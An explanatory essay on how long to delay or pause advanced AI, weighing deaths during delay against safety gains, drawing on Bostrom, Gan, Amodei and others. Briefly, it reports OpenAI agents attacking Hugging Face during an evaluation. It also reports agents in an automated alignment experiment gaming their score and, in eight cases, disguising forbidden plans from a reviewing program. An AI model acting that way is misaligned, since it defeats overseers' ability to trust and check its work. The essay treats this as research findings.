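# Diminishing returns to delaying advanced AI and the case for a pause of limited length

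## The choice between launching now, waiting, and never launching

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all of it. Neither term has an agreed exact definition, and the border between them matters little for questions of timing. Such systems could cure most diseases and make the world much richer. They could also kill everyone, or permanently take control of the future from humans. Much of the public argument is therefore about whether to build them at all.

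Another option is to build advanced AI later, once researchers have had more time to make it safe. During the delay, people would keep dying of things that advanced AI might have cured, but a system that arrives later may be less dangerous. If each extra year of delay does about as much harm as the one before but improves safety less, then at some point another year would do more harm than good, and the best delay ends there. Someone who accepts this reasoning can consistently support a pause and oppose a permanent ban.

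*Delay* means any postponement, whether developers slow down or stop. A *bounded pause* is a delay in which developers deliberately stop development or deployment, intending to resume after a limited time.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics have compared developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, and Hunt and Yampolskiy, in a 2023 magazine article, called it riskier. If the comparison holds, the sensible policy is never to launch. A person who puts the revolver down is safe, and waiting until tomorrow to play would not change the odds.

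The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), thinks this comparison gets the starting position wrong. He instead compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of a fatal heart attack. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it works, the patient gets many more years in better health.

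Bostrom compares humanity to a patient who could die from an operation but will die more slowly without it. The patient has to decide when to have the operation as well as whether to have it, because a more skilful surgeon may become available next month, but the patient may not live that long. Humanity is also at risk while it waits. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from age-related and other medical causes, and civilisation faces dangers that have nothing to do with AI.

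Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known advocates of a ban, may disagree with Bostrom more about when to build superintelligence than about whether to build it. They want a worldwide prohibition of unlimited duration, and they think building it with present methods would almost certainly mean doom. But Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building it eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

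The surgery comparison has its own weaknesses. A patient consents and risks one life, whereas launching superintelligence would risk everyone's life, including the lives of those who had refused, and a failure could leave no later generations. The comparison also assumes that a successful operation would cure the disease. These are serious objections to treating humanity as a single patient, but they don't refute the narrower point that not building the technology would also result in deaths, which is enough to make timing a real question.

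### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom begins with his simplest model, a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. *Launch* means full deployment, which he treats as a single event. He grants that advances and deployments may in reality be gradual, but he expects the same trade-off to hold. The *catastrophe probability* in this model is the chance that launch immediately kills everyone. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, instead defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control, which might not kill anyone immediately.

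Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average living person 40 more years. That is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30), rounded. With superintelligence he assumes medicine good enough to hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average. Writing $x$ for the catastrophe probability, an immediate launch raises average life expectancy if

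$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds whenever $x$ is below $1 - 40/1400$, or about 97 percent.

The same model can be expressed in *hazard rates*, which almost every later model of the problem uses. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is constant, the average wait for the event is one divided by the rate, so forty remaining years correspond to a 2.5 percent hazard of death per year. Over longer periods, the probability of the event is slightly less than the sum of the hazards, because the event can happen only once. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of $1-e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent rather than 12.

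With $m_0$ for the yearly hazard of death before launch and $m_1$ for the hazard after a successful one, and with weights $q_0$ and $q_1$ for how good life is in each period, Bostrom's condition becomes

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

The 97 percent break-even risk depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years, which rests on an assumption about medicine that nobody can yet test. Bostrom also considers a less successful outcome, in which ageing remains unsolved and people gain only 20 years, for a total of 60. The break-even risk is then lower but still high, at one in three if the quality of life doesn't change and two in three if life becomes twice as good.

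### What the model leaves out

The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching. It has no bearing on whether to wait.

Launching now can be far better than never launching and still be worse than waiting a year. Suppose an immediate launch has a 50 percent chance of causing catastrophe, and a year of safety work would lower that to 45 percent. Launching now gives an average of 700 years, against 40 for never launching, so it passes Bostrom's test. But waiting the year before launching gives about 750, even after accounting for a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year.

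The 97 percent figure is a break-even point for average life expectancy, which is only one of the things people care about, so it does not show how much danger people should accept. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 of every 100 people would pass the test if the other four went on to live 1,400 years each, but hardly anyone would agree to it. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

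He also adopts a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal view* also counts the welfare of possible future people, including those whose existence depends on what we choose now. Human extinction is terrible on the person-affecting view because of what it does to roughly eight billion people. The impersonal view adds the loss of everyone who might have lived after them, so a few decades of delay seem a small sacrifice if they make extinction less likely.

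### A steady cost and a falling benefit

Once waiting is an option, the argument for a limited delay needs two premises.

The harm from waiting stays roughly steady from year to year, while the benefit falls. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk of death before launch stays at 2.5 percent a year, so about the same proportion of the people still alive die in the tenth year of delay as in the first. Safety researchers, meanwhile, presumably deal with the most tractable problems first. Even if they removed a constant proportion of the remaining risk each year, there would be less left to remove. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and each year of work removes a tenth of what remains, the first year lowers it by five percentage points, the tenth by about two, and the twentieth by less than one.

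The early years of a delay may reduce risk enough to justify the wait, while later years may not. The best time to launch is when another year would reduce risk by just enough to offset the harm from waiting. Anyone willing to estimate how quickly risk falls and how quickly that harm accumulates can calculate the date. Economists call this kind of choice an *interior optimum* because it lies between the two extremes of launching now and never launching.

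A limited delay is best only when the initial risk is substantial and safety research can reduce it. If the first year of waiting removes too little risk to outweigh the harm of waiting, the best choice is to launch now. This happens when the initial risk is low, and it can also happen when safety research is making little progress. In Bostrom's model, never launching can be best if the initial risk is extremely high and safety progress is negligible.

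Both premises could also turn out to be false. The harm from each year of delay might rise sharply if powerful but not yet fully deployed systems made the world more dangerous, or fall if ordinary medical advances slowed ageing. The benefit of each further year might not decline smoothly either. It depends a good deal on what happens around the *capability threshold*, the point at which systems able to serve as AGI exist but nobody has fully deployed them. Researchers could then study those systems instead of their weaker predecessors, so some authors would save most of the waiting for that stage.

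### How the idea developed

The trade-off predates the current AI industry. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated that each second of delay in settling our galactic supercluster forgoes the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even on his most conservative estimate. He nevertheless concluded that utilitarians who count all possible people should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He added that a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe that destroys the species instead. Binder's minimal timing model from 2021, summarised in Bostrom's 2026 paper, addresses a related conflict. It assumes that humanity faces a constant background danger of extinction,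 which an aligned superintelligence would end. Humanity should then wait only while the chance of a successful launch grows proportionally faster than the chance of surviving to attempt one shrinks. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones asked how many years a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. His answer depended heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the tolerable risk rose sharply once the AI could also reduce mortality. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom worked out the best delay in the person-affecting case under many combinations of risk, safety progress and attitudes to the future. Later that year, Gan dropped the assumption that anybody knows how fast safety research reduces risk, and asked what a regulator can still promise.

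That last step brought the models much closer to policy. Gan's regulator wants to guarantee that the monthly hazard of catastrophe stays below a ceiling and that development is not delayed so many months that a rival could catch up. The regulator can meet both limits if safety research is productive. But if the research is weak, the same ceiling may require years of delay, and the regulator has to commit before knowing how productive the research will be.

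### "An extra year or two"

Until 2026, the length of a delay was discussed mostly by theorists and in open letters. The best-known letter, published in 2023, called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not sign it. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he maintains that the models of that time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to do much deception or hacking.

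In September 2026, Amodei changed his position on the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must improve AI capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction.

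Amodei is optimistic because he thinks researchers are learning a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. That is plausible, but as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so the benefit is hard to check.

The proposed lengths have since moved further apart. In a sequel published on November 30, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he made a first concrete commitment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous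 level of capability, as he supposed for the sake of argument, the waits would total twelve weeks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected to the longer figure as well. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubted that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. It favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, it would have American developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

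## What each year of delay costs

The greatest harm from delay is the deaths of people whom advanced AI might have saved. Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023, since updated) puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million, out of about 8.2 billion people. That is roughly 173,000 a day, slightly more than the 170,000 (62 million a year) that Bostrom uses. The yearly death rate is about 0.77 percent, the same figure as in *All countries*, a table from INED, the French institute for demographic studies.

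### Why 63 million is a ceiling

Bostrom expects a death rate of about 0.07 percent a year after a successful launch, at which nearly 6 million people would still die annually. Launching a year earlier could therefore save at most 57 million of the 63 million people who now die each year. If the launch had an even chance of causing catastrophe, the expected saving would be half that. Even after a successful launch, the AI would have to produce the cures, and health systems would have to get them to people who can't pay for them.

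If clinical trials and the slow spread of new treatments add a fixed lag, they change who dies because of a delay but leave the number of deaths about the same. Suppose cures take ten years to reach everyone after advanced AI is launched. The people who die during a one-year delay would have died anyway, because the cures would have come too late for them. But the delay also makes the cures arrive a year later, and the people who die in that later year would otherwise have been saved. The lag reduces the number of deaths the delay causes only if some of the work can go on during the delay, for example if researchers run trials of AI-designed drugs while the most capable systems stay undeployed, or if ordinary medicine finds the cures first.

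The ceiling will also rise. Ritchie and Mathieu report United Nations projections in which yearly deaths keep increasing as the world's population ages, until they match yearly births. Births should stay near 135 million a year for the next two decades and then slowly decline.

### Illness, poverty and other dangers

During a delay, people would also stay ill and poor for longer than necessary. Bostrom accounts for this with quality weights, so if life after launch is twice as good, each death during the delay is twice as great a loss.

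People who survive the delay lose less than this suggests. In Bostrom's model they can expect the same long life after a successful launch whenever it comes, so they get the better years later instead of losing them. Someone who cares less about later benefits will still count the postponement as a loss. But the model handles suffering badly because all its quality weights are positive, so an extra year before launch counts as a small gain even for someone who spends it in severe pain.

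Forgone income is harder to compare with deaths. Bostrom cites a 2007 paper in which the economists Hall and Jones point out that extra consumption quickly loses value as societies get richer, while extra years of life stay valuable. If so, the income rich countries forgo during a delay matters much less than the deaths. Forgone income matters more in poor countries, where extra income still buys necessities.

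Advanced AI might also have reduced other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) treats the background danger of extinction as the only harm from waiting, because it considers only whether humanity realises its potential. For people alive today, extinction is probably a smaller danger than ordinary death. If, purely for illustration, causes other than AI had a 0.1 percent chance of wiping out humanity each year, they would add about 8 million expected deaths a year, an eighth of the ordinary toll. As Bostrom pointed out in reply to a reader, catastrophes from which humanity eventually recovered could also be devastating for the living, so the full danger to them is larger. Only the part that advanced AI would have removed counts as a harm of delay, and nobody knows how large that part is.

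### Early years cost less than later ones

In Bostrom's model, waiting does steady harm because each person has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before launch. At that rate, about 200 million people worldwide would die in the first year, more than three times the number who actually die each year.

The mismatch arises because a constant risk of death ignores how real deaths cluster in old age. Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years is about right, but at a constant 2.5 percent a year, 22 percent of people would be dead within ten years and 8 percent would still be alive a century from now. Most people alive today are young enough that few of them will die in any one of the next several years, but the survivors' death rate will climb as they age.

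As a rough calculation, suppose the death rate among people alive today starts at 0.77 percent and grows by the same proportion every year. The rate has to grow by about 3.6 percent a year for the average remaining life to be 40 years. The table compares the share of today's population that would have died by the end of a delay under the two patterns.

| Length of delay | Constant rate of 2.5 percent | Rate that starts at 0.77 percent and climbs |
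|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 12% | 4% |
| 10 years | 22% | 9% |
| 20 years | 39% | 20% |
| 40 years | 63% | 50% |
| 80 years | 86% | 97% |

The rising death rate takes a little over 30 years to reach 2.5 percent. Each year of delay is less deadly than Bostrom's model implies before that point, and deadlier afterward.

This affects timing, but not his comparison between launching now and never launching, where only the average matters. In his model, a person who dies before a successful launch loses about 1,400 years. Ignoring the chance that the launch fails, the first year of delay therefore shortens the average person's expected life by 35 years at the death rate he assumes, and by about 11 at the actual rate. Eleven years is still a large loss for one year of waiting, but it is less than a third of his figure.

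The correction strengthens the general case for a limited delay. If the harm from each further year rises while the benefit falls, the harm is more likely to eventually exceed the benefit than if it stays flat. The correction also makes short delays less harmful and very long ones more harmful, at least for people who already exist.

The harm from a year of delay varies widely around the average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects everyone to have after launch, so waiting a year adds almost nothing to that person's risk of dying. Most of the harm falls on old people, who will account for a growing share of deaths. The United Nations (2024) projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or above, compared with 17 percent in 1995.

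The national figures in Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) are crude rates, which aren't adjusted for age, so an older country can have a higher death rate even if its people live longer. In INED's table, 11.4 of every 1,000 people die each year in Europe and 7.5 in Africa, although life expectancy is about 80 in Europe and 64 in Africa. If cures reached both continents equally fast, a one-year delay would therefore lead to more deaths per head in Europe. Bostrom argues that poor people should generally want an earlier launch, partly because they have fewer years left on average. For a short delay, though, the share of people about to die matters more than the average years remaining, and that share is smaller in Africa.

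### Would AI bring much longer lives?

The estimated loss from a year of delay depends more on how many years of life a person would gain by surviving the delay than on any other assumption. In Bostrom's main case the gain is about 1,400 years, while in his less successful case, where ageing remains unsolved, it is only 20. At the actual death rate, a year of delay therefore shortens the average person's expected life by 11 years in the main case and about eight weeks in the other.

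Even some of Bostrom's harshest critics also expect that an aligned superintelligence would bring radical life extension. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that the thought of policymakers getting hold of Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares, but he considers the prospects for such life extension excellent. He traces a similar optimism to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay in which Amodei imagines AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade.

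There are better grounds for doubting how soon such treatments would arrive and how many people would get them. AI can speed up the search for new drugs, but somebody still has to show that each drug works in people, then make it and distribute it worldwide. Bostrom himself says that systems just short of AGI probably wouldn't cut death rates quickly, partly because many medical innovations need extensive trials and then more time to reach enough people to matter globally. A superintelligence might design better trials and predict their results more accurately, but the trials would still need patients, and some effects take years to appear.

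Treatments for ageing are especially slow to prove. In a group of 10,000 healthy 20-year-olds, about seven would die in a year without treatment, too few to show whether a drug could keep them young for centuries. Trials in frail old people would give answers sooner because more of them die. Doctors might therefore learn fairly quickly that a therapy saves people in their eighties, while the 1,400-year figure would remain a guess for a very long time. That uncertainty matters more for the calculation than for the first patients, because someone dying of heart failure would gladly take 20 more years without proof that the therapy could give them centuries.

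The record so far doesn't suggest that radical life extension is close. Bostrom says that technical progress in longevity medicine has been slow. Global life expectancy rose from 70.9 years during the pandemic to 73.3 in 2024, according to the United Nations, but much of that rise was recovery from COVID-19. Because past progress was made without superintelligence, it is weak evidence about what superintelligence could do and better evidence about what will happen during a delay.

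Delaying advanced AI is extremely harmful only if AI would greatly extend the lives of people alive today and nothing else would do so in time. Anyone who doubts that AI would do this, or who expects ordinary medicine to do it anyway, has reason to expect less harm from waiting.

### Medicine without AGI

DaystarEld, a commenter on LessWrong, objected that Bostrom's paper tests many different rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely biotechnology is to lengthen lives without superintelligence in the next 20 to 40 years. DaystarEld described the result as the outlook of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family." Bostrom's main tables leave out the possibility of such advances in biotechnology, although he accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could postpone the best launch date considerably.

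That description is unfair to Bostrom, who discusses at length how the interests of the young and the old differ. But the criticism that he has not supplied the estimate is correct. The omission matters more the longer the delay. A breakthrough 20 years from now would not help people who die in the next two years, so it barely changes the cost of a short pause, but it could completely change the cost of a delay of several decades.

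Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. They might then prefer to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because five years at the present risk of death and 45 at a tenth of it add up to the equivalent of nine and a half years of current mortality. They might prefer this even before the breakthrough arrived, since they could already expect to survive a long wait and would have more to lose from a rushed launch.

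Wider use of cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains in the hope of reviving people later, could also reduce the harm from delay, because some of those who die in the meantime might not be permanently lost. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anybody uses them, so cryonics currently does little to reduce that harm. He considers the social obstacles to wider use formidable.

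### What carries on during a pause

During a pause on new AI systems, doctors and researchers could keep using the existing ones, and would probably get better at it. The pause would therefore forgo only the extra benefit that newer systems would have brought.

The size of that extra benefit depends on what the pause stops. If developers stop training more capable models but keep selling the ones they have, users lose only the improvements. Anthropic's 14-day commitment is narrower still, because it restricts the use of a new model for building its successors, which by itself takes nothing away from medical research. People would lose far more under a ban that also shut down data centres. The loss from a pause after AGI exists but before full deployment could fall anywhere between these extremes, because developers might keep the system out of use entirely or let it work under close supervision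 on a few well-defined problems, such as designing drugs. Bostrom mentions that specialised applications of AGI might bring medical breakthroughs without full deployment.

One reader who replied to Bostrom on LessWrong argued that he had posed a false choice between building superintelligence and gaining almost nothing, because people can get very ambitious benefits from technology, including AI, without giving machines both autonomy and general intelligence. Bostrom partly agrees. He sees some hope that AI short of superintelligence could speed up longevity research, and he takes this as a reason to pause late, when the systems available during the pause would be more capable. They disagree about how much such systems could achieve, and settling that would take experience with them.

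Bostrom warns that a pause would also prolong people's exposure to dangerous uses of existing AI, some of which more advanced AI could have helped to prevent. The more capable the systems left in use, the more harm they can do, so a late pause, which preserves the most benefits, also leaves people exposed to the most danger.

### If death rates change before launch

The death rate could rise or fall around the time AGI becomes possible. Systems just short of AGI might help find new medicines, but they might also spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable large swarms of autonomous drones, or raise the stakes between great powers enough to start a major war. Bostrom thinks a sudden large change in the death rate is more likely to be an increase, since weapons could spread faster than cures.

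He calculates how each change would affect the best length of a pause. The figures below come from his scenario in which AGI-capable systems already exist and safety research makes rapid progress that later slows. He assumes that life after launch is twice as good as life now and, unless the table notes otherwise, discounts future benefits by 3 percent a year. Each column is for a different probability of catastrophe at the start of the pause.

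| Yearly death rate before launch | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to 1/1,400 | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| Falls to 1/1,400, with a 1.5 percent discount rate | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |
| Stays at 1/40 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Rises to 1/20 | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

(The values 1.3 and 6.3 years recur because safety progress slows abruptly at those points in the scenario.)

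Even when mortality is close to zero, the best pause is often still short, partly because most of the safety gains come early and partly because the discount rate reduces the value of benefits that arrive later. Bostrom notes that if people stopped dying, it could still be best to launch without an extremely long delay, as long as life after launch would be much better, people somewhat preferred to get benefits sooner, and safety kept improving.

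Doubling the death rate shortens the best pause only modestly in most of these cases, even though such a doubling would be an enormous disaster. Five percent of the world's population is about 400 million people a year, more than six times the number who die now. A smaller disaster, such as a pandemic that killed 20 million people a year, would raise the world's death rate by about a quarter of a percentage point and barely change these results.

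The table also shows why Bostrom's starting death rate of 1 in 40 a year matters. Adding the death rate to the discount rate gives a rough measure of how fast the value of a future launch shrinks while people wait. The sum is 5.5 percent a year in his standard case, about 3.1 percent when mortality collapses, and 8 percent when mortality doubles. With the actual death rate of 0.77 percent, it would be about 3.8 percent, which is closer to the case of collapsed mortality than to the standard one. For a pause of a few years, the row Bostrom meant to represent a medical revolution may therefore describe the present world better than his standard case does.

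## How much risk each extra year removes

Anyone can use death counts to estimate roughly how much harm a year of delay does, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a year of safety research prevents. The argument for a limited delay still depends on that benefit shrinking over time, and people who disagree about pausing often make very different assumptions about how it changes.

### Four ways the risk could fall

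Suppose an immediate launch has a 50 percent chance of causing catastrophe. The table shows four simple ways that chance might fall while developers wait. The numbers only illustrate the shape of each decline.

| Years of delay | Steady decline | Fast start | Breakthrough | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 30% | 50% | 47% |
| 2 | 41% | 18% | 50% | 46% |
| 5 | 30% | 15% | 50% | 45% |
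| 10 | 17% | 12% | 5% | 45% |
| 20 | 6% | 7% | 5% | 45% |

In a steady decline, each year of work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, here a tenth. Bostrom's basic model has this form. It would make sense if advanced AI had many separate flaws that were about equally hard to find, because researchers would then find about a tenth of the remaining flaws each year, leaving fewer for the next.

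With a fast start, researchers remove 40 percent of the remaining risk in each of the first two years, but only 5 percent a year after that. This could happen if some flaws are much easier to fix than others and researchers fix those first. This pattern best fits Amodei's hope that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

In the breakthrough column, the risk does not fall until the eighth year, when somebody solves a hard problem and it drops sharply. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a view close to this. In a stall, researchers soon learn what they can from existing systems and then need more capable ones to study. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would have roughly this effect.

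A delay has a natural end if the risk removed by each extra year falls steadily, or is large at first and then drops. If reducing the risk depends on a breakthrough, that favours either a long delay or none. If progress in reducing the risk stalls, that favours resuming development fairly soon.

The breakthrough pattern looks less unusual when the date of the breakthrough is uncertain. If researchers have a 10 percent chance of solving the problem in any given year, the average risk falls by 4.5 points in the first year and 1.7 in the tenth, almost as it does in the steady decline. But the two patterns differ in what people learn along the way. In a steady decline they could choose a launch date in advance, whereas with a breakthrough they would do better to wait for the solution, provided they could recognise it.

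### Do the easy gains come first?

In many fields, each advance takes more effort than the one before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If safety research is similar, a fixed number of researchers would remove a smaller fraction of the remaining risk each year, and even the assumption of a steady decline would be too optimistic. But research effort could grow during a pause. The chip industry kept the doubling going for decades by hiring more people, and AI companies could add automated researchers.

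An experiment published in August 2026 gives some idea of what automated researchers can do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small language models to behave better. The agents worked on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks, in which users disguise a harmful request to get the model to comply.

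Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent looked through earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents used the scores to decide what to try next, repeating the process for up to 48 hours. The scoring rule gave zero to any method that failed to improve even one of the tests. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and hid one further test from the agents to see whether the improvements would carry over.

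For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. But the comparison favours the agents, because the people had to submit an idea without seeing any results, whereas the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts and so probably did well partly by luck.

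Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The retrained version scored 65 percent in automated audits of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

These results make a fast start plausible for failures that researchers already know how to measure, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk that would remain afterwards. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no tests, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. An agent that works by raising a score cannot address them. The agents also mostly refined existing ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic technique, which built on published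 work. That was enough for a familiar problem, but it might not be for one that needs a new idea.

Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each experiment took a week instead of 30 minutes, five agents would need 30 weeks to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where researchers get feedback more easily.

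Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Usually the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program reviewing its proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. But these agents did not try especially hard to avoid detection, and a system that tried harder might succeed.

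Automated research could also go wrong without any cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment work is too vague to check against a clear standard. Such research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither the agents nor their human supervisors notice. Developers would then believe they had made a system safe when they hadn't. During a pause, the risk would appear to fall faster than it did, and developers might resume too soon.

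According to Gan, Amodei thinks current models have made safety research much more productive in the last few years. Chen and colleagues' results support that claim for measurable failures. But the best length of a delay also depends on how long research would continue at this pace, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a very long halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares propose an unlimited ban on advanced AI systems, the computing infrastructure behind them, and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the eventual transition to superintelligence. Those people would first have to be born and grow up, so the plan implies a wait of decades.

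Such a long wait makes sense if the most important problem is unlike the ones researchers are solving now. Soares has compared building safe AGI to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all the danger comes from having to succeed on the first attempt that matters. If they are right, researchers learn little about a system that could overpower its developers by training sycophancy out of a small model, because nobody can test the more powerful system under realistic conditions and be sure of surviving a failure.

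A short pause would achieve almost nothing if the solution required several discoveries that each depended on the last. Suppose there are five, and each takes four years on average, with a constant chance of success while researchers work on it. The chance of finishing all five would be about 1 in 6,000 within two years, 11 percent within ten years and 56 percent within twenty. Each extra year of the pause would add more benefit than the year before for about 16 years, and less after that.

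There is another reason why people who are almost certain of catastrophe should expect little from the early years, even if research is going well. If the hazards over the whole transition to advanced AI add up to $H$, the probability of catastrophe is

$$P = 1-e^{-H}.$$

A 99 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of about 4.6. If researchers halve that hazard, the probability falls only to 90 percent. A second halving brings it to 68 percent, a third to 44 and a fourth to 25. The gains are 9, 22, 25 and 19 percentage points, so they start to shrink only at the fourth halving. In general, repeatedly removing the same fraction of the hazard brings growing gains until the probability falls to about 63 percent.

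In Bostrom's basic model, the gains from delay shrink from the start, because each year removes a constant fraction of the probability itself. So when risk is very high, whether returns diminish depends partly on which quantity a modeller chooses to reduce. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably reply to advocates of a short pause that disappointing results after two years would be no reason to stop waiting.

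The weaker part of the case for a long halt is the expectation that it would eventually lead to a solution, because researchers would have to keep making progress for decades without more advanced systems to experiment on.

### Needing better systems to study

Belrose thinks researchers have already tried working under those conditions, with poor results. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, she wrote, people working on alignment had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, philosophical argument and occasional toy experiments. She considers most of that work useless or misleading. She notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares's organisation and a leader in theoretical safety research, has since admitted that its efforts failed.

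Her explanation is that alignment depends on trial and error. Researchers see how a system misbehaves, try to correct it and check whether the correction worked. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have limited them to models she thought they could already align pretty well, and nobody could have tested ideas about more dangerous ones. She expected plausible but false theories to take hold as a result.

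Belrose also doubts that developers can stop capability research and leave safety research intact. One of her examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This training made language models less harmful and also much more useful. A pause that banned such work would also stop some of the safety research it was meant to allow time for.

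The years before 2020 are a poor guide to a pause that began now, because the field was small then and had no capable models. Researchers in a pause would keep the models they already had. In 2023 those would have been GPT-4 and its rivals. In 2026 they would include models that can run hundreds of safety experiments with little supervision. Belrose's objection therefore gets weaker the later a pause begins, but it doesn't disappear, because researchers could eventually run out of things to learn from those models.

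Chen and colleagues' experiment also suggests that weak models remain useful test subjects. Their main targets were tiny by current standards, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the agents' methods also worked on larger models. However, those models were less than five times the size, and the failures were familiar. Nobody has shown that lessons from today's models carry over to systems capable of escaping human control.

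Gan's main model assumes that safety knowledge gained now reduces the hazard of every later system by the same proportion. If some of that knowledge becomes obsolete as capabilities advance, an early year of research will remove less of the later risk than the model implies.

Supporters of slowing down can accept much of this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that extra time is more valuable late in the transition, partly because smarter AI systems could then help with alignment and governance. Vinding is more sceptical in *Thoughts on AI pause*. He considers it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do good overall, and refers readers to Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. He adds that humans could create a terrible future while fully in control of AI. If so, a year of delay would have to do more than lower the chance of losing control.

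### From 75 percent to 40

Gan estimated the productivity of safety research from two probabilities in the AI Futures Project's proposal. Both probabilities concern the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

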